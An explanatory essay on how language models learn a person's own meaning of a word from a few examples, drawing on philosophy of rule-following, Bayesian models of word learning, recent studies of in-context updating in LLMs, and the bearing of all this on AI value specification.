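# Teaching AI models a person's own concept from a few examples, and what it shows about specifying values

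## What does it mean to teach a model your own meaning of a word?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn what words mean from text that other people have written. Someone who uses a word in their own way has to teach the model the difference, and most people try to do this with a few examples. How well this works matters to anyone who wants a model to sort, filter or recommend things by a personal standard. It also matters for value specification, the older AI safety problem of how to convey to an AI system what it should aim for or respect, so that it acts accordingly in situations nobody showed it.

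A home cook might ask a model to mark the healthy meals in her recipe collection. She uses "healthy" to mean cooked from scratch with few ingredients, but the model takes it to mean low in fat and sugar. For much of the collection, the difference doesn't matter because the meals fit both meanings or neither.

| Meal | The cook's answer | The model's answer, given only the word |
|---|---|---|
| Lentil soup made from six ingredients | healthy | healthy |
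| Pork belly roasted with salt and fennel | healthy | not healthy |
| Frozen low-fat lasagne with thirty ingredients | not healthy | healthy |
| Deep-fried chicken nuggets from a packet | not healthy | not healthy |

Here, a concept is a rule, stated or not, that sorts cases into those a word covers and those it does not. The cook's concept is idiosyncratic, meaning that it is her own version and differs in some cases from what most people or the model would say. Her intent is how she would classify meals, including ones she has not shown yet. The model's default concept is how it classifies meals when it has only the word and no examples. The pork belly and the lasagne are disagreement cases, as long as she does not use them as examples. They help show whether the model has learned her concept, because a model whose answers did not change at all after her examples would still get the soup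 and the nuggets right.

The model's default meaning comes from two rounds of training. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. In that writing, "healthy" appears near mentions of salads, calorie counts and warnings about saturated fat, and much less often near remarks on the length of an ingredient list. In instruction training, which comes next, developers train the model to respond as an assistant would, using requests paired with good answers and people's ratings of the model's own answers. Most raters presumably share the common meaning of "healthy", so this round is unlikely to weaken the default.

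Together they give the model a prior, meaning whatever it favours before seeing the person's examples. The prior covers more than the default concept, because it also affects which other rules the model will learn easily. "Cooked from scratch" is probably easy to learn because it is a familiar idea in food writing. Hardly any learner would try "has an odd number of letters in its name", even though it is a definite rule for sorting meals.

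### Two ways to give a model examples

The cook can use in-context learning, which means putting her examples in the prompt as a list of meals with her label after each, followed by the meal she wants judged. The model's weights don't change, and the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the text the model is processing. She can instead use fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the examples. For each example, the training procedure measures how far the model's output is from the label she wants and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The change persists even when the examples are no longer present. In both methods, each labelled meal is a demonstration, an example of the wanted answer.

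Prompting and fine-tuning can lead a model to generalize differently from the same material. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave pretrained models matched information either in the prompt or by fine-tuning and tested what they could do with it. In-context learning generalized more flexibly overall, though fine-tuning sometimes did better than earlier work had suggested. Fine-tuning generalized better when its data also included inferences that a model had drawn in context. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different results for formal languages, which are artificial languages with strict grammars. Fine-tuning did better on test items similar to the training items, and the two methods did equally well on dissimilar ones. In-context learning was also more sensitive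 to which symbols the language used, even when the grammar stayed the same. This sensitivity may matter for the cook, because the word "healthy" already has many associations. But neither study tried to give a familiar word a personal meaning, so they do not settle which method would serve her better.

Work on teaching models new words comes a little closer. In *CoLLEGe*, Teehan, Lake and Ren (2024) begin with a student at a first philosophy lecture who works out the new sense of words like "idealism" from the lecturer's examples. They argued that models did this badly, because fine-tuning was laborious and example sentences in a prompt could distract as well as inform. On fill-in-the-blank questions modelled on an American graduate admissions test, a model prompted with one example sentence for a new word answered 14% correctly, and with four sentences 22%. Their own method, which uses the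 same sentences to compute an embedding (the list of numbers by which a model represents a word), reached 35% and 45%. These scores come from an earlier generation of models. The new word was also represented by a token with no established meaning in the model, so the task didn't test the cook's main difficulty, where an existing meaning interferes with the new one.

### Why examples do not fix a concept

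Suppose the collection holds 100 meals and the cook labels ten. There are 2^100 ways to sort the meals into healthy and unhealthy, and her labels rule out all but 2^90 of them, which is still more than 10^27. Any meal she has not labelled is healthy in exactly half of the remaining classifications. A learner that treated these as equally likely could therefore judge an eleventh meal no better than it could before she labelled anything.

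Most of the rules that still fit the labels are arbitrary lists with no pattern. Rejecting them for that reason requires a preference for some rules over others, which the labels don't supply. Even with those rules gone, if all ten of the cook's examples resemble the soup or the nuggets, "low in fat and sugar" and "cooked from scratch from few ingredients" fit them equally well. Such examples are underspecified, and the cook may not realize it, because each one looks to her like a clear case of what she means.

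In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) considered a teacher who defines "two" by pointing at a pair of nuts. The learner may think "two" is the name of that particular group of nuts. Saying "this *number* is called two" helps only a learner who already understands the word "number". Likewise, "this is the king" tells someone how to use a chess piece only if they already know what a piece in a game is. Pointing "can be variously interpreted in every case", so whether it works depends on what the learner already knows.

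More examples do not remove the difficulty, as a later passage of *Philosophical Investigations* shows. A pupil has learned to continue number series on command and has practised up to 1000. When told to keep adding 2 past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, and when the teacher protests, he replies that he went on in the same way. Everything he did up to 1000 fits "add 2", but it also fits "add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000". Saul Kripke later sharpened the puzzle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. In his version, a person has never dealt with numbers larger than 57, and "quaddition" is a function that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All of that person's past sums fit both functions, so the puzzle is what makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57. Wittgenstein's response was that following a rule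 does not come down to choosing an interpretation of it. People follow a signpost because they have been trained to and because there is a custom of using signposts.

W. V. O. Quine drew a more radical conclusion from a case about translation, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. A rabbit runs past and a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai". The translator can test the translation "rabbit" by asking "gavagai?" in front of more rabbits, and of an owl, and noting when the speaker agrees. But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so the speaker's answers fit "undetached rabbit part" just as well. Quine held that there is no fact about which translation is correct. The cook's problem is less radical. Two rules that classified every possible meal the same way would count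 as one concept in the sense used here. Her problem is with rules that match on the meals she has shown but differ on others. There is something to find out about those other meals, since she can be asked.

Nelson Goodman's example concerns prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, he called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time *t*, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations support two predictions about the first emerald examined after *t*, that it will be green and that it will be blue. Anyone can invent endlessly many more predicates of this kind. Goodman argued that "grue" can't be disqualified just because its definition mentions a time, since a language could take "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" as its basic words, and in that language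 the definition of "green" would mention a time. He thought "green" is favoured because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have projected it from old cases to new ones far more often.

Examples leave a word's meaning partly open, and Wittgenstein's custom and Goodman's entrenchment both settle the rest by what a community already does. This works well for most teaching, and a language model picks up much of what the community does in pretraining. That gives the model a prior, which every learner needs however well the examples are chosen. But the cook's usage differs from the custom, so her examples have to work against the same prior that makes it possible to learn from ten examples at all.

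### From meals to values

*Communicating concepts in value learning*, an early post by the AI alignment writer Charlie Steiner, described what a good learner of human values would be like. Many proposals of the time amounted to ordinary regression or classification, in which the system is shown the right answer in a great many situations and fits a function to them. Steiner thought this needed far too many labels and risked teaching "stuff that humans can be convinced is good" in place of what is good. Steiner wanted a learner that could grasp a concept "based on just a few examples", as people do, with unlabelled data making up for the missing labels. Steiner suggested that it should store the examples and apply them afresh whenever its understanding of the world improved. The post also noted that this approach could struggle with a concept the system has not already learned, because its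 picture of the world may lack the features that would make the concept easy to pick out.

A present-day language model roughly matches what Steiner asked for. It gains knowledge from pretraining on unlabelled text, and a handful of labels then has to pick a concept out of that knowledge. By 2019, though, Steiner had lost confidence in the plan. In *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, Steiner (2019) calls the concept that people want to convey "a very small target to hit", with many other hypotheses that match the data about as well. The size of the target depends on the listener. A traveller could get an ancient Roman to sort horses from other things with some gestures and broken Latin, but teaching potassium-40 would take a long course of instruction, because the Roman has a short label ready for horses and nothing for potassium-40. The cook's concept falls somewhere between,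 since the model is familiar with all its parts but associates them with other words.

Steiner also worried about learners that fit the examples too well. The rule that best predicts people's labels is "whatever these people would label this way", which differs from what they meant wherever they make a mistake. With meals this is manageable, because if the cook labels a stew home-made and then remembers the packet sauce in it, she can correct the label. With a word like "good" it is much less clear what she would check her label against, and Steiner came to doubt that a person always means one thing by it.

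That contrast is the main reason to study the small task. *What is narrow value learning?*, a related post, ranks learners by the range of situations they have to handle. Learning what food someone likes is near the narrow end, and learning a person's life goals and helping to achieve them is far towards the wide end. At the widest end, people have not yet developed criteria for judging the new situations, so nobody can supply the correct answers, as the cook can for her meals. Her task still resembles the large one in that the model starts with its own meaning, which competes with hers. The two problems are also directly connected if, as *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2023) argues, what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. Success with meals would not guarantee success with values. A commenter on Steiner's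 post illustrated this with a burrito that resembles all the good examples but contains a self-replicating nanobot.

The small task lets us count the model's errors. The cook sets aside forty disagreement cases, gives the model her examples and compares its answers with hers. Because there are only two labels, each answer on those forty meals matches either her concept or the model's default, so she can check whose concept the model learned. She can also check whether the model keeps using her concept in new cases. It might learn to accept roast pork belly but go back to counting fat when it reaches the goose, or sort her dinners as she would but go back to judging by sugar when she asks about breakfast cereals.

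## How can the part owed to the examples be separated from the part owed to the prior?

People learning a word, like a model learning what the cook means by "healthy", see only a few examples and bring expectations to them. In the late 1990s the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum proposed an account of such learning that keeps the two influences in separate terms. It treats the learner as weighing hypotheses about what a word covers and revising their probabilities by Bayes' rule. For two rival hypotheses, the rule is:

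posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 3 to 1 mean that one hypothesis is three times as probable as the other. The prior odds hold before the learner sees any examples, and the posterior odds hold afterward. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the examples would be under one hypothesis than under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, so the prior odds contain everything the learner brought to the task and the likelihood ratio contains everything the examples contributed.

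### Why examples favour narrow concepts

In Tenenbaum's number game, a participant sees a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept and judges which other numbers belong to it. According to *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), people shown 16, 8, 2 and 64 are almost certain that other powers of two belong, think an even number such as 24 might, and consider 23 extremely unlikely.

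All four examples are even, so "even numbers" fits them as well as "powers of two" does. The size principle explains why people prefer the narrower rule. Suppose the examples are picked at random from the concept. There are 50 even numbers up to 100, so under "even numbers" each example had a 1 in 50 chance of being picked. There are only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so under "powers of two" the chance was 1 in 6. Each example therefore multiplies the odds for "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6, or about 8.3, and all four together multiply them by about 4,800.

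Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) applied this reasoning to word learning. A child who hears four Dalmatians called "feps" could take the word to mean Dalmatians or dogs in general. If the word meant all dogs and the examples were a random sample, it "would be quite surprising to observe only Dalmatians called feps" (quoted in Spencer, Perone and colleagues, *Learning Words in Space and Time*). Xu and Tenenbaum called this a suspicious coincidence. Hearing just one Dalmatian called a fep would not be a coincidence, so it leaves the wider meaning open.

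The size principle alone would favor rules that are too narrow. "Powers of two except 32" covers only five numbers and fits the same four examples, so by the size principle the examples are about twice as likely under it as under "powers of two." "Powers of two" is still the more probable rule overall, because hardly anyone would consider the version without 32 beforehand, so its prior is tiny.

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) describes the final step, hypothesis averaging, which lets the learner generalize without settling on one hypothesis. The probability that 24 belongs to the concept is the total posterior probability of all the hypotheses that include 24. These hypotheses include every interval, such as "20 to 30", as well as the mathematical rules, so the learner can also generalize to nearby numbers.

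This account describes people well but not exactly. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), an automated research system explored 272,700 human answers to the number game and arrived at a variant that gives each example less weight than an ideal Bayesian learner would. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) reports that a neural network first trained to imitate Tenenbaum's model, then fitted to human answers, predicted people better than the original. The size principle is also in some doubt. When Bazigaran and Sohn removed it, their model's average divergence from human answers fell slightly, from 0.36 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

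### The cook's collection in numbers

Suppose the usual meaning of "healthy" covers 40 of 100 dishes, the cook's meaning covers 10, and the model starts with odds of 49 to 1 in favour of the usual meaning, which gives hers a probability of 2%. She picks the lentil soup as an example of a healthy dish. The soup fits both meanings, but if she was picking at random from the dishes she considers healthy, it had a 1 in 10 chance of coming up under her meaning and a 1 in 40 chance under the usual one. The example therefore multiplies the odds for her meaning by 4. Three such examples multiply them by 64, which is more than 49, so her meaning becomes the more probable one even though all three dishes fit both meanings.

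Now suppose a computer draws dishes at random from the whole collection and she only labels them. If it draws the soup and she labels it "healthy", both meanings predict that label, and the draw didn't depend on her concept. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the label favors neither meaning. Only a dish on which the meanings differ, such as the pork belly, can help distinguish them. If she mislabels 5% of dishes, her label for the pork belly had a 95% chance under her meaning and a 5% chance under the usual one, so it multiplies the odds in favor of her meaning by 19.

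The table shows the probability of her meaning after each number of examples, if these two meanings are the only candidates.

| Examples | She picks them, and they fit both meanings | Drawn at random, and they fit both | Drawn at random, and they separate the meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 8% | 2% | 28% |
| 2 | 25% | 2% | 88% |
| 3 | 57% | 2% | 99% |

Random draws are less wasteful than the third column suggests. Her meaning covers only ten dishes, so it must leave out at least thirty of the forty that the usual meaning covers. So at least 30% of randomly drawn dishes will separate the two meanings, and she can expect the second one by about the seventh draw.

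The factor of 4 for picked dishes depends on how she picks. Someone who wants to give clear examples may choose dishes that are healthy in every sense. If she would have been equally likely to choose the soup whichever meaning she had in mind, its likelihood ratio falls back to 1. So the same three dishes can be strong evidence or no evidence, and because the dishes alone don't show which, a learner has to make some assumption about the person who chose them.

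Taking logarithms makes Bayes' rule easier to use for measurement, because multiplication becomes addition. The cook's meaning starts with log odds of −3.9. Each picked dish that fits both meanings adds 1.4, and each dish that separates them adds 2.9. Someone who could measure the learner's log odds before and after the examples could subtract to find how much the examples contributed.

### Do language models update in this way?

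There is some theoretical reason to expect a language model to combine a prior with the examples in its prompt. A system that predicts text from many different sources does better if it can work out from the context which source the text came from. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses a 2022 proof that an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of certain simple text-generating processes can learn from its prompt by implicit Bayesian inference. The proof relies on assumptions about those processes, so it does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

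Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the idea on ordinary language models. Their work, which first appeared in November 2025, fits this equation to the models' answers:

log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples in the prompt, b is the prior log odds, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is a discount. If α is 0, every example counts in full, as Bayes' rule requires for independent examples of equal strength. If α is between 0 and 1, each example adds less than the one before. Turning the log odds back into a probability gives an S-shaped curve, so behaviour changes little at first and then switches sharply around where the log odds cross zero. With the cook's picked dishes, where b is −3.9 and γ is 1.4, her meaning becomes more likely than not at the third example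 if α is 0, but only at the eighth if α is 0.5.

Bigelow and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They gave it a prompt with up to 128 answers that matched a persona, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning, then asked whether it would say various statements. Instruction training makes such answers unlikely, so the examples had to overcome a default, as in the cook's case. They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards the persona. With steering, the model switched to the persona after fewer examples, as expected from a change in b.

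The equation's predictions correlated at about 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B, and for a sentiment task with swapped labels. Llama-3.1-70B switched after only a few examples.

The correlation of 0.98 is less decisive than it sounds. The researchers held out certain strengths of steering but fitted the equation to data for every number of examples, so the test doesn't show that it can predict the effect of 50 examples from the effect of ten. They also fitted averages over 100 random prompts, whereas the cook has only one prompt, which may behave much less smoothly. The equation treats every example like the pork belly, as evidence against the default. It has no term for the size of a concept, so its success doesn't show whether language models learn from picked examples that fit both meanings.

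In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) considered a simpler explanation for these curves, that the model copies word pairs from earlier in the prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B lists of nouns that traced random walks around two hidden layouts, a grid and a ring, and let the prior depend on the layout's complexity. The model started with lower odds for the grid, which takes more information to describe. With only two layouts, though, any other difference between them would explain this equally well.

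Kowalyshyn and colleagues also moved internal activations from a prompt about one layout into a prompt about the other. The model's predictions shifted to the first layout, even for word pairs that had never appeared in the second prompt, which copying from that prompt cannot explain. But the effect on unseen pairs emerged only in late layers of the network, and they concluded that inference about structure and local copying operate in parallel.

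Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small networks from scratch on tasks whose exact posterior they could calculate, such as predicting rolls of biased dice. When a sequence came from a training task, the weights the network internally gave to the possible tasks closely tracked that posterior. For new tasks, networks with sufficiently varied training used a separate mechanism in a different part of their internal space.

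Yan and colleagues also studied personas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The weight on the persona in the prompt rose from one third to 0.95 over 128 statements, but they had no exact posterior for comparison. If large models also have two mechanisms, it may matter whether the model has already learned the cook's meaning, because choosing among learned meanings looks like Bayesian updating and constructing a new one may not.

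All of this concerns lists of examples, but people often convey what they mean in conversation. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. The ratings followed the plot sensibly, but the evidence varied so much from sentence to sentence that the researchers found it hard to model the updates directly, which they could do for lists.

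### Coins and forgetting

Coin flips allow a stricter test, because a Bayesian learner's predictions are easy to calculate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used small open models from the Gemma-2, Phi, Llama-3.1, Mistral and OLMoE families. They listed past flips in the prompt and measured the probability the model gave to heads on the next one. With no flips listed, every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in words did little for models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Listing flips worked much better. Three flips clearly improved Llama-3.1-8B's predictions, though even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias.

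Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models' updates were broadly Bayesian and that most of the error came from miscalibrated priors. That would be good news for the cook, because a bad prior matters less as she adds examples. But one of their experiments complicates this. When a coin changed halfway through from 75% heads to 25%, standard Bayesian updating did not match the models' predictions. To get a good fit, they had to multiply the weight of earlier flips by a constant factor with each new flip. The factor ranged from 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. At 0.91, all the flips together never count for more than about eleven flips at full weight, and at 0.31 they count for fewer than two.

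Forgetting makes sense when a coin may change, but the cook's first example is as informative as her last. A model that forgot at these rates would lose much of a long list.

### Evidence against a Bayesian reading

Some tests of whether a model is a Bayesian learner do not require knowing its prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used one that applies whenever the order of the observations carries no information. The model generates its own next observations and adds them to its prompt. This gives it no new information, so a Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift in any direction on average, a condition called the martingale property. The models satisfied it over short runs and violated it over longer ones.

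Models can also give earlier examples more weight than later ones, the opposite of forgetting. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models acting as judges discounted weak later evidence when it contradicted stronger earlier evidence. A Bayesian learner would not favour early or late examples if all were equally relevant.

The size of the update is often wrong too. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. On coin flips, the smaller models often updated too little and the larger ones often updated too much. In a second task, the models saw film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably help them predict the same user's rating of another film. *Bayesian Fine-tuning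 Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model was near chance at recommending flights based on a user's earlier choices until it had special training. A model could similarly state the cook's rule and still misjudge the goose.

Bazigaran and Sohn ran the number game on OpenAI's o1-mini, using 255 sets of examples that people had already judged. Given a single number, people extended the concept to that number's neighbours and multiples, while o1-mini mostly accepted only the number itself. With four examples, o1-mini came about as close to the Bayesian model as people did. Of the simplified Bayesian models they tried, the one without a prior fitted o1-mini best and the one without the size principle fitted it worst. This fits the single-number result, because without a prior the best hypothesis is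 the smallest one, which contains only the example. But o1-mini dates from 2024, and "healthy" probably comes with a much stronger prior than a bare number does.

Newer models estimate posteriors more accurately when they can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) described invented classes of protein to several models, gave them the prior and the details needed to calculate the probability of each experimental result, and asked for the posterior. The answers were far off without reasoning, but with it, recent open models such as Gemma-4-31B came close to the exact posterior.

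This shows that the models can calculate with Bayes' rule when the prompt supplies the prior and the likelihood, but the cook supplies neither. Filbry and colleagues' other task, a version of Twenty Questions about animals, is closer to her situation because the models had to judge for themselves how well each answer fitted each animal. Reasoning helped there too, but only Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own judgements, and only for up to ten questions.

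Bayes' rule therefore works better as a benchmark than as a description of how a model responds to a particular prompt. It shows which examples should be informative and how quickly a learner should update. But the prior, the discount and the forgetting all vary between models, so estimates of them from one person's ten examples shouldn't be trusted. Counting answers on disagreement cases is safer.

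### Counting the disagreement cases

Suppose a forum moderator doesn't count swearing as "abusive" but does count polite comments that belittle someone, while the model does the opposite. She labels 100 comments that she doesn't use as examples. Given only the word "abusive", the model agrees with her on 80 of them, so the other 20 are disagreement cases. Given her examples as well, it agrees on 84.

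Accuracy has risen by only four points, which looks like a small effect. In fact the model now gets 8 of the 20 disagreement cases right, and it has spoilt 4 of the 80 comments on which it used to agree with her. It has learned 40% of what was personal in her concept, as measured on these cases, and its overall accuracy is 84%. Other models could reach the same accuracy in very different ways:

| | Disagreement cases right, of 20 | Other cases spoilt, of 80 | Overall accuracy |
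|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Cautious model | 4 | 0 | 84% |
| The moderator's model | 8 | 4 | 84% |
| Overreaching model | 20 | 16 | 84% |

The cautious model has learned only a fifth of what makes her concept different, while the overreaching model has learned all of it but makes many new mistakes. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them, and averaging over many users obscures the difference further because most people agree with the model about most comments.

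The 40% is also imprecise, because with 20 cases its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%. A moderator who wants to compare two ways of teaching the model would need many more disagreement cases, and she may have to search for them, since a random sample of comments contains few.

### Controls for a fair test

The count means little without a baseline that uses the same instructions but no examples. That baseline has to be stable, because it determines which comments are disagreement cases, and many models give different answers to the same question on different runs. If the moderator ran the baseline only once, some of her 20 disagreement cases would be comments the model happened to get wrong on that run, and a second run would get a few of them right without any examples. She should use several runs to find the disagreement cases and separate runs to score the baseline.

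Replacing the familiar word with a made-up one shows how much the usual meaning interferes. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) used the word "bnik" for number concepts. The moderator could likewise replace "abusive" with "bnik" and keep her examples and test comments the same. If the model then got 15 of the 20 disagreement cases right instead of 8, the familiar word would have been causing some of its errors. Samanta and colleagues similarly replaced film titles with neutral labels so that the model could not draw on prior knowledge of the films.

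However, a made-up word does not remove the whole prior. The models in the "bnik" study still learned concepts with shorter logical descriptions more easily. Using a made-up word may also worsen results on the other 80 comments, where the usual meaning of "abusive" helps, so the moderator should score those as well.

The moderator also needs to test the model with another person's examples. Any set of labelled comments might make the model stricter or more lenient, and with only two possible labels, that shift can correct disagreement cases by luck. She could use the same number of examples from a different moderator, with the same balance of "abusive" and "not abusive", and score the model's answers against her own labels. If the model then got 5 out of 20 right, only 3 of the original 8 correct answers would be a gain from her examples in particular.

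Finally, the test has to include cases that separate her concept from its rivals, of which the usual meaning is only one. The model may have learned that swearing is acceptable without learning anything about polite put-downs. Suppose 8 of the 20 disagreement cases are harmless comments with swearing and 12 are put-downs. A score of 8 could then mean that the model judges all the harmless swearing correctly but misses every put-down. The four spoilt comments would fit this explanation if they were real insults containing swearing, which the model now lets pass. She can check by scoring the two kinds of comment separately.

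### Why no single percentage comes "from intent"

The 40% figure describes one model on one set of cases, so it doesn't show that 40% of the model's behaviour in general came from the moderator's intent and 60% from its prior. If the model has learned only that swearing is acceptable, it would score 60% on a test with 12 comments that contain swearing and 8 put-downs, 100% on a test with only swearing, and 0% on a test with only put-downs. None of these tests is the correct one unless the moderator has a particular stream of comments in mind, and even then the figure would change when the forum changed.

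Cases on which everyone agrees cause a different problem. When the model calls a death threat abusive, its default concept and the moderator's examples both support the answer. Either would have been enough, so there is no fact about which one was responsible. Leaving those cases out is reasonable, but the resulting percentage no longer describes the model's behaviour as a whole.

Even for a perfect Bayesian learner, there is no single way to divide the credit between the examples and the prior. Each dish the cook picks multiplies the odds of her meaning by 4, but the first raises its probability by about 6 percentage points and the third by about 32, because the two meanings are nearly level by then. The contributions add up in log odds, but the cook sees whether the model accepts her pork belly, and an example's effect on that depends on the prior and the other examples. Testers can still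 report how many disagreement cases the model got right and how many other cases it newly got wrong, provided they also explain how the cases were chosen.

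## Do people have a stable concept to teach?

Counting disagreement cases makes sense only if the moderator uses "abusive" in her own way and would label the same comment the same way next month. There is good evidence that people differ in what they mean by the same word. Each person's labels are only roughly consistent over time, which limits how accurately any model can predict them.

### How much people differ

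Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. Each participant was given one target, an animal or an American politician, and judged which of two others from the same set of ten was more similar to it. They saw all 36 possible pairs twice.

People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing, but they agreed with each other much less. Marti and colleagues put the average agreement between two people at 50%, with a range of 33% to 62% for individual words, and concluded that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. These figures probably aren't simple rates of matching answers, because if a fraction *p* of people choose one of two answers, two random people agree with probability *p*² + (1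 − *p*)², which is never below one half. Marti and colleagues' other analysis is easier to interpret.

For each word, that analysis sorted the participants into groups with similar answers. The statistical method, a Chinese restaurant process, doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. It is weighted toward few groups and adds another only if doing so predicts people's answers well enough. Marti and colleagues set the expected noise from the 88% repeat rate, so that ordinary inconsistency wouldn't count as a difference in meaning. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. They then used a formula from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed, and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants. Two random people belonged to the same group 14% to 70% of the time for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

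In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, and the number of groups was about the same. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were split on whether seals are graceful.

Most of this concerns what people associate with an animal. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin would presumably still point to the same birds as finches, so in the sense used here they may well share the concept. The disagreement about seals is closer to the cook's problem. Marti and colleagues warned that people might have disagreed about the meaning of "graceful" and not about seals. That possibility complicated their study, but it is relevant here because "graceful" is a vague word like "healthy", and people used it to sort animals differently.

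Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each of their answers. They typically guessed about two thirds, even when hardly anyone shared their answer, and guessed higher only when more than about 80% of people agreed. Someone who overestimates how many people share her concept of "healthy" has little reason to warn the model that she means something unusual, or to pick examples that would show it.

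Murthy, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Shades of confusion*. They had 485 people choose a colour for words such as "lemon" and "fairness" and say how strongly they expected others to share the choice. Across words, expected and actual agreement correlated at 0.88. But the correlation would be just as high if everyone overestimated agreement by the same amount. People may know that "fairness" is more contested than "lemon" and still overestimate how many others agree with them.

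None of this shows that a person's own version of a concept determines how they judge particular cases. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) tested this with 125 people, who wrote short definitions of nine everyday concepts, such as "plant", "jacket" and "game". They also chose which of two descriptions better matched their understanding of each concept. For "plant", one choice was between an oak in a wild forest and a potted orchid. The researchers turned each text into an embedding and predicted that people would choose the description closer to their own definition. These predictions were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions based on another participant's definition were right 60.6% of the time, so using a person's own definition added only 2.4 percentage points.

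Durstewitz and Buehler also found that 65% to 73% of the variation in distance between pairs of definitions came from some people's definitions being far from everybody else's. They took this as support for stable personal meanings, but the support is weak because each person defined each concept only once. A definition that someone worded oddly in haste would also be far from everybody else's.

Durstewitz (2026), in a companion paper of the same title, compared people's word associations for 7,619 nouns and found that they were more alike for concrete words. This may be because people can't check abstract words against a shared object. But the correlation between concreteness and similarity was only 0.17, so two people may still mean different things by a concrete word.

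### Whether models vary as people do

A model trained on text by millions of people might have learned many of their variants of a concept. If so, the cook's examples would only need to select hers. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) looked for such variety in ten small open models, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The researchers gave the models the colour task and the questions about animals and politicians. To simulate a population, they either made the models' word choices more random or varied the text at the start of the prompt, using details such as an invented person's age, home town and job.

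No model matched the variety in people's colour choices, and only a few matched the variety in their answers to the similarity questions. The models came in pairs, and one model in each pair had extra alignment training, which uses human or AI preferences between answers. The model with this training usually showed less variety than its partner, although the Gemma pair was a partial exception. The simulated people disagreed with one another at least as often as real people do, but their disagreements rarely formed distinct groups, which suggests that they reflect noise more than different concepts.

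Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer work uses other tests but also finds that models give unusually uniform answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models, some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to that prompt. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. Answers became more conformist across successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models, but less conformist in the latest generation of Claude models.

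Alignment training may get too much of the blame for this. In open models whose developers had published intermediate versions, Parikh found that the largest step came earlier, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, traced the pattern back to pretraining. They took a Llama model that had only been pretrained and used about a thousand examples to teach it to answer requests. Thirty of these were metaphors, none about the test topics. The model still favoured one image for most topics, such as a river for time. When the researchers added an example comparing time to a sandwich, the model didn't pick up the comparison until they included five to seven copies. They concluded that later training reveals and strengthens preferences the model acquired in pretraining.

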